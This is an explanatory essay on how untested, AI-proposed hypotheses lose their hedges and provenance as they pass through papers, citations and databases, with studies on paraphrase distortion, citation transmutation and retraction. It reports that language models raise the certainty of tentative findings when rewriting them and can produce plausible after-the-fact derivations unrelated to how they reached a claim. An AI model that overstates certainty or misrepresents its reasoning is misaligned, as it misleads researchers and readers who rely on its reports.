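# Labeling AI-generated speculation in the scientific record

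## What AI-generated speculation is and how it enters the scientific record

AI-generated speculation is a hypothesis, mechanism or conjecture that an AI system proposed and that nobody has yet adequately tested. Some of it enters the scientific record, meaning the papers, preprints, databases and indexes that researchers treat as the store of knowledge, where it can look no different from established results. A label is any mark on a claim, paper or database entry that shows where the claim came from or how much testing it has had.

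*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces machines that propose hypotheses back to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from chemical data. Newer systems connect language models to search tools and code, and some go all the way from an idea to a finished manuscript. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) explains that producing a plausible paper used to take a lot of time and expertise, which kept a good deal of weak material out of the scientific record. AI has reduced the effort needed to produce a plausible paper much more than the effort needed to check one. This benefits paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent or formulaic research papers, as well as any author in a hurry.

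### Hypotheses, mechanisms and conjectures

*What Are Research Hypotheses?* (Wu and Rajtmajer, 2025) traces the word "hypothesis" from Plato to current AI research and finds that authors use it for quite different things. Here it means a claim that nobody has tested yet, which is one of the definitions in that survey. AI systems deliver hypotheses as single sentences, loose research ideas, or whole proposals with a background section, a rationale and an experimental plan. Whole proposals, such as those written by Google's AI co-scientist, look a lot like papers, although nobody has run the experiments in them.

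A mechanism is an account of how something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, roughly that a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions together bring about a phenomenon. Its example is the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation and hold the heat in. The claim "Protein X drives disease Y" proposes part of a mechanism, while "Patients with disease Y have more of protein X" only describes a pattern.

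In mathematics, a conjecture is an unproved statement that somebody thinks is true, and a proof settles it. Empirical science has no equivalent of proof, so evidence can only support or count against a conjecture about proteins.

All of these are speculation when they first appear. The philosopher Peter Achinstein, in *Scientific Speculation* (2019), describes speculating as "introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for those assumptions". Scientists do this constantly, because someone must make a guess before anyone can design an experiment to test it. In 1986 Don Swanson combined separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome (a circulation disorder), and proposed a connection between fish oil and the syndrome that no published paper had made. King treats this as the classic demonstration that the parts of a new hypothesis can be scattered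 across papers that no single person has read.

The editors of the life-science journal eLife write that reviewers commonly make authors delete ideas that the data do not yet support well, so discussion sections have shrunk to the safest conclusions. In response, they introduced an optional "Ideas and Speculation" subsection. Reviewers check it only for factual errors, clarity and relevance, but the journal bars some kinds of speculation, especially anything a reader could take as advice for clinical practice. *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, part of the rulebook of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), permits new hypotheses if authors "label them clearly". Journals can therefore label speculation without banning it, and the idea of doing so is older than the AI problem.

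### Provenance and claim status

Provenance is the history of a claim: who or what proposed it, from which sources and by which steps. Claim status is how far anyone has tested it. A claim's status may be proposed, predicted, supported, replicated, proved or refuted. People tend to run these together, as if "an AI came up with it" meant "it is untested" and a human byline meant the opposite. Real cases fill all four boxes:

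| | Not yet adequately tested | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| A person proposed it | Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, on the day he published it | The greenhouse effect |
| An AI system proposed it | Most of the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins in the AlphaFold database | Hypotheses about yeast genes from Adam, a robot system that ran laboratory experiments to test them |

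Labeling work only as "AI-generated" would group Adam's tested results with a chatbot's guess. The label "untested" alone would group Swanson's proposal with that guess, which is arguably correct if the reader only wants to know what to believe.

The table simplifies real cases. "Tested" includes claims that failed. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) recounts how psychologists worked for years with ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, until a large multi-laboratory replication found little support for it. Provenance can also be mixed, as when a researcher asks an AI for ten hypotheses, picks one and rewrites half of it. The definition of speculation also depends heavily on the word "adequately", for which fields set different standards.

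Linguists separated these questions before language models arrived. In *Epistemic Modality and Knowledge Attribution in Scientific Discourse*, De Waard and Pander Maat (2012) classified the clauses of two biology papers by how certain each statement was, whether it was based on data or reasoning, and whose it was. Their scale of certainty corresponds roughly to claim status and their "source" to provenance, although their list of sources includes authors and other researchers but no machines.

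Their small study also shows that most labels on speculation are ordinary words such as "may", "might" and "suggest", which linguists call hedges. Every clause that fell short of full certainty contained such a cue or depended on a clause that did, so a sentence with no cue was always a statement of fact. Two papers are too few for statistics, as they acknowledge, but the pattern means that speculation reads as established fact once its hedge is removed, because scientific prose has no separate mark for "established".

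*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that hedges are close to ubiquitous in most fields, but rarer in two journals whose mathematical content may not need them. AI-written hypotheses often contain only one hedge. Wu and Rajtmajer reproduce an example from SciAgents, a 2024 system, that would read like a result without its opening words, "We hypothesize that". The rest states flatly that chips for handling tiny amounts of fluid will transfer heat much better if engineers build in materials modeled on living things.

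### Preprints, peer review, retraction and databases

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review. According to guidance on the site of the EQUATOR Network (2022), which collects standards for reporting health research, preprint servers should display a clear warning that preprints have not been peer reviewed and a permanent notice on any that are withdrawn.

Peer review is the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts who usually do not work for the journal. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* says that people widely debate its value, but that it helps editors choose papers and often helps authors report their work better. Reviewers do not normally repeat the experiments, and peer review does not test hypotheses in a discussion section.

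Retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper from the literature. The paper stays in PubMed, the main index of medical research, with the tag "Retracted publication", and ICMJE makes authors responsible for checking their reference lists for retracted papers. Post-retraction citations, which a paper receives after its withdrawal, are common enough to have their own research literature.

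A curated database stores claims in a fixed format, such as one row per link between a protein and a disease. Specialists called curators fill it from papers, often with the help of software. Many of these databases tag each entry with a standard evidence code that identifies the kind of evidence behind it, such as a laboratory experiment or a computer prediction.

### How "protein X may drive disease Y" loses its "may"

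In a hypothetical case, a biologist notices that patients with disease Y have high levels of protein X and asks an AI system why. The answer is several paragraphs long and includes the sentence "protein X may drive disease Y". At this stage, the word "may" still marks the claim as speculation, and the chat log still shows that it came from an AI system.

The biologist likes the idea and puts the sentence into the discussion section of a paper. This is where the sentence's AI origin is most likely to be lost, even if the biologist is honest. ICMJE does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source, so the sentence gets no reference, and readers take an unreferenced sentence in a discussion section to be the author's own thought. The paper might include a disclosure, which is an author's statement of how AI was used in the work, but a line such as "we used a language model to improve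 the text" does not identify any particular sentence. Ma also cites large-scale evidence suggesting that journal policies have not made disclosure reliable.

If the biologist asks a model to polish the draft, the model could also remove the "may". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how paraphrasing changes certainty by having five language models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Another model then judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Human raters did the same for a sample of pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, and the judging model matched their consensus better than the average rater did. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the certainty of the original, sometimes lowering it. The claim about protein X is tentative, and for the most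 tentative sentences, four of the five models raised the certainty in 50 to 75% of cases, counting both paraphrases and rewrites in newspaper style.

Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the certainty unchanged reduced the average rate of distortion in paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases in certainty no longer outnumbered decreases. Any single sentence still had a high chance of being distorted.

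Published text shows hints of the same thing. *SciZoom* (2026) counted hedges in machine-learning abstracts and found that they fell 22.8% after AI writing tools spread, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. This fits the laboratory result, but a before-and-after count cannot rule out a change in writing fashion, and the paper does not extend the finding to other fields.

Next, a second research group needs background on disease Y, so they write "protein X drives disease Y" and cite the biologist's paper. People overstated findings like this long before language models. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which the media inflated around 30% of scientific findings, although that figure is for press coverage, not citations between papers. De Waard and Pander Maat planned to study how hedges and attributions "erode" as a claim turns into a fact, but their 2012 paper doesn't measure this.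 They did find that references mostly accompany statements of certainty. A reader who sees a reference after an unhedged claim will reasonably assume that the cited paper reports an experiment supporting it.

Then a text-mining program scans the second paper and suggests a new database entry stating that protein X causes disease Y, with the reference. Researchers have built software that detects speculative language so that databases can separate candidate facts from known ones. Such software might well have detected the "may" in the biologist's paper, but the second paper states the claim without it. An evidence code could correct the problem if the curator goes back to the first paper and notices that it contains no experiment on the point. If the curator assigns the code from the second paper alone, the entry looks better supported than the original claim.

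Finally, somebody asks another AI system what causes disease Y. The system retrieves both papers and the database row, and answers that several sources, including a curated database, show that protein X drives the disease, although all three trace back to one guess with no experiment behind it. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering" because an AI system's claim returns through another AI system and passes for independent confirmation. Chauhan argues that the preconditions for such failures already exist, but does not claim that current systems have produced all of them.

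Repeated rewriting by a model adds more distortion in some kinds of text than in others. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, nearly all the distortion in scientific findings came with the first rewrite. In radiology reports it kept building, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

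The record that an AI wrote a speculative sentence is easier to lose than the sentence's hedge. A hedge such as "may" is part of the sentence, so anyone who copies the sentence exactly also copies the hedge. The AI origin is recorded only in the chat log, so it is lost the first time someone pastes the sentence elsewhere.

### Marking, tracking and filtering

Marking means attaching a label that readers can see, such as a hedge, a heading like eLife's, a warning on a preprint, or an evidence code. Tracking means recording how a claim came about, whether or not any reader looks at the record. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes an "epistemic record" in which the AI system logs its significant intermediate claims and their grounds as it works. Logging during the work matters because a model that explains a claim afterwards can produce a plausible derivation that has little to do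 with how it reached the claim. For protein X, such a record would show that the idea came from a model, but the second research group would not see this unless somebody linked the record to the sentence.

A filter keeps material out of the record, or removes it, instead of marking it. Peer review is partly a filter. Ma describes another, which the preprint server arXiv introduced for computer science in October 2025. The server now accepts survey articles in that field only after they pass peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write. A filter spares readers from interpreting a label, but it rejects good guesses along with bad ones, and it could easily have rejected Swanson's.

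To be useful, a label must be attached to a claim, stay attached when others cite, index, summarize or copy the claim, and change what readers do. The second requirement is called label persistence. The third might mean that readers decide not to cite the claim as fact or spend money following it up. eLife's "Ideas and Speculation" heading is used only when authors opt for it. Citations to the paper do not include the heading, so a guess from that section can appear in a later paper's introduction as if it were a finding.

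## Arguments and models: why the origin of a hypothesis might need a label

A long tradition in philosophy implies that recording where a claim came from is wasted work. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, meaning how someone thought of a claim, from the context of justification, meaning the evidence and reasoning that support it. On this view, only justification bears on whether to believe the claim. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but few people would think chemistry textbooks should label the structure as coming from a dream.

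On this view, labels should show how well tested a claim is, not who or what proposed it. The blogger tsp (2026), in *Why Scientific Papers Should Still Be Written by Humans*, admits to reading papers as lists of statements whose authorship doesn't matter if they are correct.

Once a claim has been thoroughly tested, its origin seems not to matter. A robot, Adam, proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, but their justification comes from laboratory results. An untested claim has little or no justification yet, and people still have to decide whether to test, cite or ignore it. They often rely on what they know about its source, and AI systems are unusual sources in several ways.

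One argument for labeling the origin of a hypothesis is the volume that AI systems could produce. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year and hears 40 from colleagues can test half of them. If AI systems send it 4,000, it can test one in 200. Almost all of them are "untested", so a label for claim status no longer helps the laboratory choose. Knowing the source would help if some sources had better track records than others, but the label would have to name the particular system, because "AI-generated" is too broad.

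Users of the same model also share its errors. Suppose an adviser gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If three researchers each ask a different, independent adviser, all three get the wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. If they all ask one model that always answers the same way, all three are wrong 20% of the time. Real cases fall in between, since models vary their answers and different models learn from overlapping text. In an opinion post without measurements, tsp argues that terminology and emphasis converge when everyone's drafts pass through the same few models, so similar wording is no longer a sign that two people independently thought alike.

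Accountability may be another reason to label AI-generated hypotheses. A scientist who publishes a guess can explain what prompted it, and loses some reputation if it was silly. Ma describes authorship as having worked as a costly signal that somebody was serious. Whoever publishes an AI system's guess does take responsibility for it, as a defender of Reichenbach could point out, but may not know why the system proposed it. A label would at least warn readers that the author might not be able to explain the guess.

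### Double counting and lost hedges

The remaining reply to Reichenbach is that readers can count the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake. In its odds form, the rule multiplies the prior odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a biologist puts the odds that protein X drives disease Y at 1 to 4, or 20%. She reads the literature and judges that its likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Then she asks an AI system that learned from the same literature, and it answers that protein X probably drives the disease. If she treats this answer as fresh support, also with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. The claim has gone from probably false to probably true without any new evidence about protein X. Another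 restatement, counted the same way, would take her to 87%.

A pure restatement should have a likelihood ratio of 1, because a system that only repeats the literature would give the same answer whether or not the claim is true. If the AI system added something that justified a ratio of 1.5, such as a connection between two papers that she had missed, she should end up at 53%. To choose the ratio, she has to know which sources the system used and what it did with them.

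This reply supports a label that shows which earlier sources a claim came from, which is slightly different from the label it seems to support, one that shows whether a machine was involved. A review article by a human expert causes the same error if the biologist counts it as new evidence. Scientists built up beliefs this way long before language models, as Steven Greenberg showed by mapping the citations behind one claim about a muscle disease. Machine involvement matters mostly because machines can restate claims so easily.

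Claims can also lose their hedges as they are restated. If each restatement keeps a claim's "may" with probability 0.8, and nobody restores a lost one, about 33% of claims (0.8⁵) still have it after five restatements. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the other rows show how high the retention rate has to be for hedges to remain.

| Chance that one restatement keeps the hedge | After 3 restatements | After 5 | After 10 |
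|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that every restatement carries the same risk. But when Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific findings repeatedly, the first paraphrase caused nearly all the damage. The calculation probably fits better when a different person or system makes each restatement.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

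*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a research community that tests one claim repeatedly. A false claim gives a positive result with probability α (the false positive rate), and a true claim gives a negative result with probability β (the false negative rate). All positive results are published, but only a fraction of negative ones are, either because journals reject them or because researchers never write them up.

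Readers see the published results and don't know that others are missing. After every paper, they update their belief in the claim by Bayes' rule, until it rises above an upper threshold and the claim becomes an accepted fact, or falls below a lower one and they discard the claim.

The updating rule is easiest to follow in log odds, which turn multiplication into addition. Each published positive result raises the log odds by ln((1 − β)/α), and each negative result lowers them by ln((1 − α)/β). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75. Starting from even odds, three positive results in a row raise belief above 99.9%, the strictest threshold in the paper.

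Suppose a false claim is tested 1,000 times, with about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If all the results are published, readers will reject the claim. If all the positive results but only 5% of the negative ones are published, readers see 50 positive results and about 48 negative ones, and each positive result changes their confidence in the claim more than each negative one does. On average, each new paper then makes the claim look more credible.

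With these error rates, the formulas imply that further research makes things worse if the publication rate for negative results is below about 9% of the rate for positive ones. Above that point, false claims can still be accepted by chance. The main numerical finding of Nissen and colleagues is that many false claims are accepted as facts when the rate for negative results is below roughly 20 to 30% of the rate for positive ones, depending on how much evidence the community demands. They cite a set of antidepressant trials to show that real rates can be lower still. Of 38 positive trials, 37 appeared as positive papers. Of 24 negative trials, 3 appeared as negative papers and another 5 appeared with a positive spin.

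Demanding more evidence is only a limited remedy. When the false positive rate is 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results are published, stricter thresholds increase the chance of accepting a false claim, because they let more biased evidence accumulate before the claim is settled.

Some of these results raise doubts about the value of labels that show origin. Initial belief usually makes little difference to the outcome, except when tests are very error-prone and standards are weak. A label saying "an AI system proposed this" mainly lowers a reader's initial belief, so its effect should mostly disappear if researchers go on to test the claim. The outcome depends far more on what they do with negative results.

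The model does, however, give a reason to care about a hypothesis's origin. Nissen and colleagues consider cases where the real false positive rate is higher than the reported rate, for example because researchers tried many comparisons and reported only the ones that worked. If the real rate is 25% and readers believe it is 5%, the break-even point rises from 9% to about 59%. An AI system that tests 1,000 false hypotheses against a dataset will find about 50 that pass at the 5% level. A reader who sees one of those without knowing about the other 999 tests will badly overestimate the evidence for it. In such cases, the justification for a hypothesis depends partly on how it was found, which makes Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification less clear.

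The paper does not discuss restatements, but they are easy to add because only the ratio between the two publication rates matters. Suppose each positive paper attracts one AI-written summary that readers mistake for another positive result, while negative papers attract none. Positive results then count double, and the break-even point doubles to about 19%.

None of this estimates how many accepted facts are false. Real researchers get bored with a claim and drop it, and they may need less certainty to reject a claim than to accept it. A negative result also becomes more interesting once everyone believes the opposite. When Nissen and colleagues made negative results easier to publish in their model as belief in a claim grew, far fewer false claims became accepted as facts.

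### Cheap generation and costly checking

Publishing more results always helps the readers in that model because they can read everything without spending time or effort. Some researchers defend selective publication because a bigger literature is harder to search. Ma starts from the effort of reading and checking, and argues that AI has upset the balance between that effort and the effort of writing. The result is "epistemic pollution", unreliable material that looks like real science and builds up in preprint servers, peer review, citation records and the data used to train new AI systems. The term covers careless work as well as fraud. For peer review, Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

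Checking an argument takes a lot of work, partly because every reader has to do it again. The author writes the argument once, but anyone who wants to know whether it holds must find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions and see whether the evidence supports the claims.

Ma doubts that using better AI to check papers will be enough, because paper mills can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones get, and because a checker has to work through papers one at a time while generation scales easily. The first reason is stronger. Generation also happens one paper at a time, and in formal mathematics a proof checker such as Lean can determine whether a proof is valid. Outside mathematics, though, checking some claims requires experiments. A model can propose a role for protein X in seconds, but testing that proposal takes months of work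 with cells and mice.

This argument both supports and weakens the case for labels. An author knows where a sentence came from and can record it with almost no effort, whereas a reader would have to reconstruct its origin, often without success. But the people who pollute the scientific record most have strong reason to omit the label. Labels can therefore sort only the work of honest authors, and the rest has to be filtered in some other way.

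### Mathematicians and the word "conjecture"

Mathematicians had a version of this argument in the 1990s. Physicists working on string theory were producing many striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate them. In 1993 the mathematicians Jaffe and Quinn proposed in *Theoretical mathematics* to welcome such work as long as everyone labeled it.

Jaffe and Quinn thought that unmarked speculation goes wrong without proofs to correct it, and that others can't tell which parts are safe to build on. Students copy the style without the background for it. They also argued that when a theorist has already claimed full credit for a result, nobody else gains much by doing the hard work of proving it, so people abandon the area. Jaffe had seen something like this. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions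 in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues resumed their own work on the problem and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn proposed "truth in advertising" as the remedy. In speculative work, authors would write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally the title would also contain a word like "speculative", so that the label would persist in every citation of the paper.

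Jaffe and Quinn also noticed that when labels are missing, readers guess from the source whether a result has been proved. Mathematicians presumed that anything in a physics journal was unproved, and they presumed the same of every paper by the string theorist Edward Witten. Jaffe and Quinn thought this was unfair to Witten. A label that says only "AI-generated" likewise encourages readers to judge a claim by its source.

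The journal invited replies, and many were angry about the tone. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah agreed that distinguishing proofs from looser arguments is important but found the proposal "too authoritarian". He wrote that new fields often begin with dubious reasoning, and that the person with the idea may deserve more credit than the person who tidies it up. In the same collection, Benoit Mandelbrot, known for his work on fractals, accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting a police state.

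Some of the quieter objections are more useful for designing labels. The historian Jeremy Gray asked about honest mistakes. An author who sincerely believes a proof is complete will not mark it as a conjecture, and the referee may believe it too. Gray mentioned a major error in Henri Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics, which two eminent judges missed and Poincaré later caught himself. Similarly, a scientist who pastes in an AI system's sentence without realizing that it is speculation will not label it. Gray also worried that a "theoretical" label would let good mathematicians publish without trying their hardest to find the proof.

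Albert Schwarz, a mathematician working in a physics department, thought a single flag was too crude. In 1987 he had guessed that a certain knot invariant could be obtained from quantum field theory, and a year later Witten gave a detailed though unrigorous argument for it. Under the Jaffe and Quinn scheme, both would count as conjectures. Schwarz wanted flags of different colors and a scale of terms, from "conjecture" for something that rests on analogy or examples to "pretheorem" for something that lacks only technical details. Morris Hirsch suggested adding dates, so that confidence in a theorem would decline if 30 years passed without an independent proof.

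In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston rejected ranking work on a single scale from speculation to rigor. He argued that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. He had a personal stake, since Jaffe and Quinn had used his geometrization theorem as an example of a grand claim whose missing proof became a roadblock. Thurston replied that he had a proof, had checked it thoroughly, and had mailed lecture notes to about 1,200 people, but that others struggled to follow because his way of thinking about the subject was so unfamiliar. As a counterexample, he cited his earlier field, foliations, which people also deserted even though he had published proofs of his most important theorems there. If he is right, missing proofs were not the only reason people abandoned research areas, and labeling speculative work would not have prevented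 it.

*Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, by Jaffe and Quinn, answered that labeling speculation does not suppress it. It added that the critics were mostly leading mathematicians, who can judge new work for themselves, while everyone else depends on the literature, especially people far from the main research centers or reading decades later. This seems to be the best argument in the exchange, and it applies well to biomedicine. A specialist in disease Y may recognize a guess about protein X without help, but a graduate student or a text-mining program probably won't. However, both sides relied on anecdotes, and neither measured whether labels change what mathematicians do.

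### A journal for untested ideas

David Horrobin founded the journal *Medical Hypotheses* in 1975 as a separate venue for medical speculation. He believed that peer reviewers block unfamiliar ideas, so the journal had none. The editor chose papers that were interesting and coherent, whether or not they were likely to be true. Every citation to the journal contained the word "Hypotheses", so each one carried roughly the persistent flag that Jaffe and Quinn later asked for.

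In July 2009 *Medical Hypotheses* published online a paper by Peter Duesberg of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues, which asserted that "there is as yet no proof that HIV causes AIDS". An AIDS journal had already rejected it. The editor of *Medical Hypotheses*, Bruce Charlton, accepted the paper two days after Duesberg submitted it, according to *Elsevier retracts Duesberg's AIDS Denialist article*, a page from AIDSTruth, a group that campaigns against AIDS denial. Researchers had estimated that the South African government's support for such views had caused more than 300,000 deaths, and the paper disputed estimates of this kind.

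According to *Paper denying HIV–AIDS link secures publication* (Corbyn, 2012), critics pointed out that the medical index MEDLINE listed the journal even though it had no peer review. The publisher, Elsevier, withdrew Duesberg's article and had it reviewed after the fact. *Elsevier issues ultimatum to Medical Hypotheses editor* (AIDSTruth, 2010) reprints news reports that five anonymous reviewers unanimously rejected it, along with a second paper, which argued that Italy's health ministry seemed to doubt that HIV was the sole cause of AIDS but did not itself deny the link. The official reasons for withdrawing Duesberg's paper were its quality and the possible damage to public health.

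Elsevier told Charlton to introduce peer review or resign. He refused to do either, and the company fired him in May 2010. In *The Medical Hypotheses Affair*, Charlton (2010) defended his decision by stressing the importance of airing radical ideas. Several scientists on the advisory board took his side, including the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran, who had published in the journal 15 times. Ramachandran said there was nowhere else to publish ideas that seem implausible but would matter a great deal if true. Charlton's successor brought in outside reviewers to judge the premise, originality and plausibility of each hypothesis.

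Elsevier's filter did not keep the paper out of the scientific record for long. Duesberg revised it, tried more than four other journals and published it in late 2011 in an Italian anatomy journal. Corbyn reports that one of the paper's two peer reviewers was the journal's editor-in-chief. In 2014 *Frontiers in Public Health* published an article supporting HIV denial. After an investigation, the publisher relabeled it as an opinion piece, but it was later retracted.

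Duesberg's paper had the wrong label, so the case does not show that labeling speculation failed and peer review had to step in. "Hypothesis" suggests an idea that nobody has tested yet, but researchers had been testing the link between HIV and AIDS for more than two decades. The accurate claim status for Duesberg's position was "refuted". A venue for untested ideas needs somebody to check that they are untested, which is much easier than deciding whether a new idea is true. AI-generated hypotheses will need the same check, since a model can propose an old, discredited mechanism as easily as a new one.

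eLife's "Ideas and Speculation" subsections come closer to this, because the speculation sits inside a paper that reports actual data and reviewers still check its facts. Duesberg's paper, which questioned the effectiveness of drugs against HIV, would probably have failed both that check and the journal's ban on anything resembling clinical advice.

eLife's heading is a weaker label because it does not appear in citations, while a citation to *Medical Hypotheses* at least shows the journal's name. The heading is also optional, so when one paragraph of a discussion section is labeled, readers may put more trust in an unlabeled guess next to it.

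## Citation and retraction studies: what happens to a warning after publication

The protein X story is hypothetical, but *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a real belief about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibers produce β-amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibers. At least 200 articles described this as likely or as established fact.

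Greenberg searched English-language papers in PubMed up to October 2007 for statements of the belief and noted the references given for each one. He found 242 papers and 675 citations. He recorded which papers contained experimental data on the question and whether each citation supported or criticized the belief. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

The supporting data came from four papers, all by one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers.

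Nobody refuted the six critical papers, but few researchers cited them. Of 214 citations to the experimental papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. The laboratory that produced those four also produced two of the critical papers. It never cited the data in one of those two, though it cited other experimental papers on β-amyloid 104 times.

In the model by Nissen and colleagues, false claims become accepted because negative results stay unpublished. Here the negative results were published, but each critical paper received on average about 4% as many citations as each supportive one. With the error rates used earlier, more research makes a false claim look more credible when a negative result is less than 9% as likely as a positive one to reach readers. The 4% figure is below that threshold, if citations are a fair guide to what readers come across.

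### How a "may" became a fact

Part of the belief was that β-amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle, which would make it more likely to be a cause of the disease. Greenberg found this claim about timing in 27 papers, variously worded as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact.

One citation chain involves only two papers. The first, from the laboratory with the supportive data, suggested that certain β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes of IBM" (inclusion body myositis). In 2006 Murphy and Golde wrote that the appearance of such deposits "precedes vacuolization in IBM muscle fibers", meaning that it comes before small cavities form in the fibers. They cited the first paper for this claim, though it had said only "may". Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone.

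Researchers also presented their own hypotheses as findings. Another paper included the claim that "our previous studies demonstrated" the early timing, citing three articles. Two of those articles had proposed the timing only as a hypothesis, and the third didn't mention it. Across the literature, nine of the 37 citations given in support of the timing claim were to papers that didn't mention it.

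The claim then helped to raise money. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, which released nine. One cited two papers to present the early timing as a fact that justified the proposed research. The first paper called the timing a hypothesis. The second called it likely but cited the first as support, so both references depended on the same guess. Eight of the nine proposals contained biased or invented support.

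The belief grew mostly through papers that had no data on it. Greenberg counted the chains of citations leading from one paper to the next and found that 95% passed through four review articles by a single research group. One experimental paper had found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers misread it as confirming the belief, and over ten years their citations led to 7,848 supportive chains.

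Greenberg studied one belief, which he picked because it mattered to patients and directed research, so the case gives no estimate of how often hypotheses come to be treated as facts this way. Deciding whether a sentence expresses a hypothesis or a likelihood also takes judgment, and he did not test experimentally whether the belief was true. But a reader can check each link in the chain against the papers, which makes the case stronger evidence than a count of hedges.

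### Retraction, the best-studied label

To find out whether later papers preserve a hedge, researchers have to read every sentence that cites the hedged claim. Retractions are much easier to track, because PubMed tags the retracted papers and most retractions have a known date. Researchers have been counting citations made after retraction since the 1990s.

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) is the largest study of what authors write when they cite retracted papers. Hsiao and Schneider took all 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020 and searched about two million open-access biomedical articles for sentences citing them. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, to avoid blaming authors who had already submitted their manuscripts. This left 13,252 citing sentences or table cells,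 which they call citation contexts.

Software then searched for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr" in each citation context and in the five sentences on either side, for the word "error" in the context itself, and for papers that cited the retraction notice along with the retracted article. Hsiao and Schneider read every match to exclude false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms". If a paper acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all its mentions of the retracted work as acknowledgments. Even so, only 722 of the 13,252 contexts, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Authors also kept citing the retracted papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction, mostly in introductions and discussions.

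The 5.4% figure covers only authors who cited a retracted paper, and leaves out everyone who noticed the retraction and dropped the reference. A label could work very well and still produce a figure this low if the few remaining citations came from people who had missed it.

Citation counts can help show whether retraction discourages citation, but only with a comparison group, since citations to most papers decline with age anyway. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (Zhu, Jia and Leung, 2024) compared 87 retracted papers about microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) with 1,620 unretracted papers from the same journals and months. The two groups did not differ significantly in citations after the retraction date, and the paper concludes that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. However, the odds of a paper collecting more citations after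 that date than before it were 38% lower for the retracted group (confidence interval 4% to 60%), so retraction probably does discourage some authors from citing a paper. Among 478 articles that cited the retracted papers afterwards, 19 (4%) noted the retraction, which is close to the figure from Hsiao and Schneider.

Retracted findings also spread through articles that don't cite the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier case study of one retracted paper. In that study, 35 later articles described the paper's methods or results, and 161 further articles cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A reader who checked every reference in those 23 articles against PubMed would not have found the retraction.

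### The exception of Wakefield's paper

Authors who cite retracted papers acknowledge some retractions very often. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that purported to link the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Ten of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010.

In *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019) read 1,153 works that cited the Wakefield article. Of the works published between 2005 and 2010, 38.2% mentioned the partial retraction. Of those published between 2011 and 2018, 71.7% mentioned either the partial or the full retraction, and in 2018 alone 88.5% did (54 of 61).

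Citations to other famous retracted papers also acknowledge the retraction unusually often, though the effect is weaker. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies in which 38% of citations to one retracted Covid-19 paper, and 47.5% of citations to another two, acknowledged the retraction. For larger collections of mostly obscure papers, the figure is usually between 1% and 8%.

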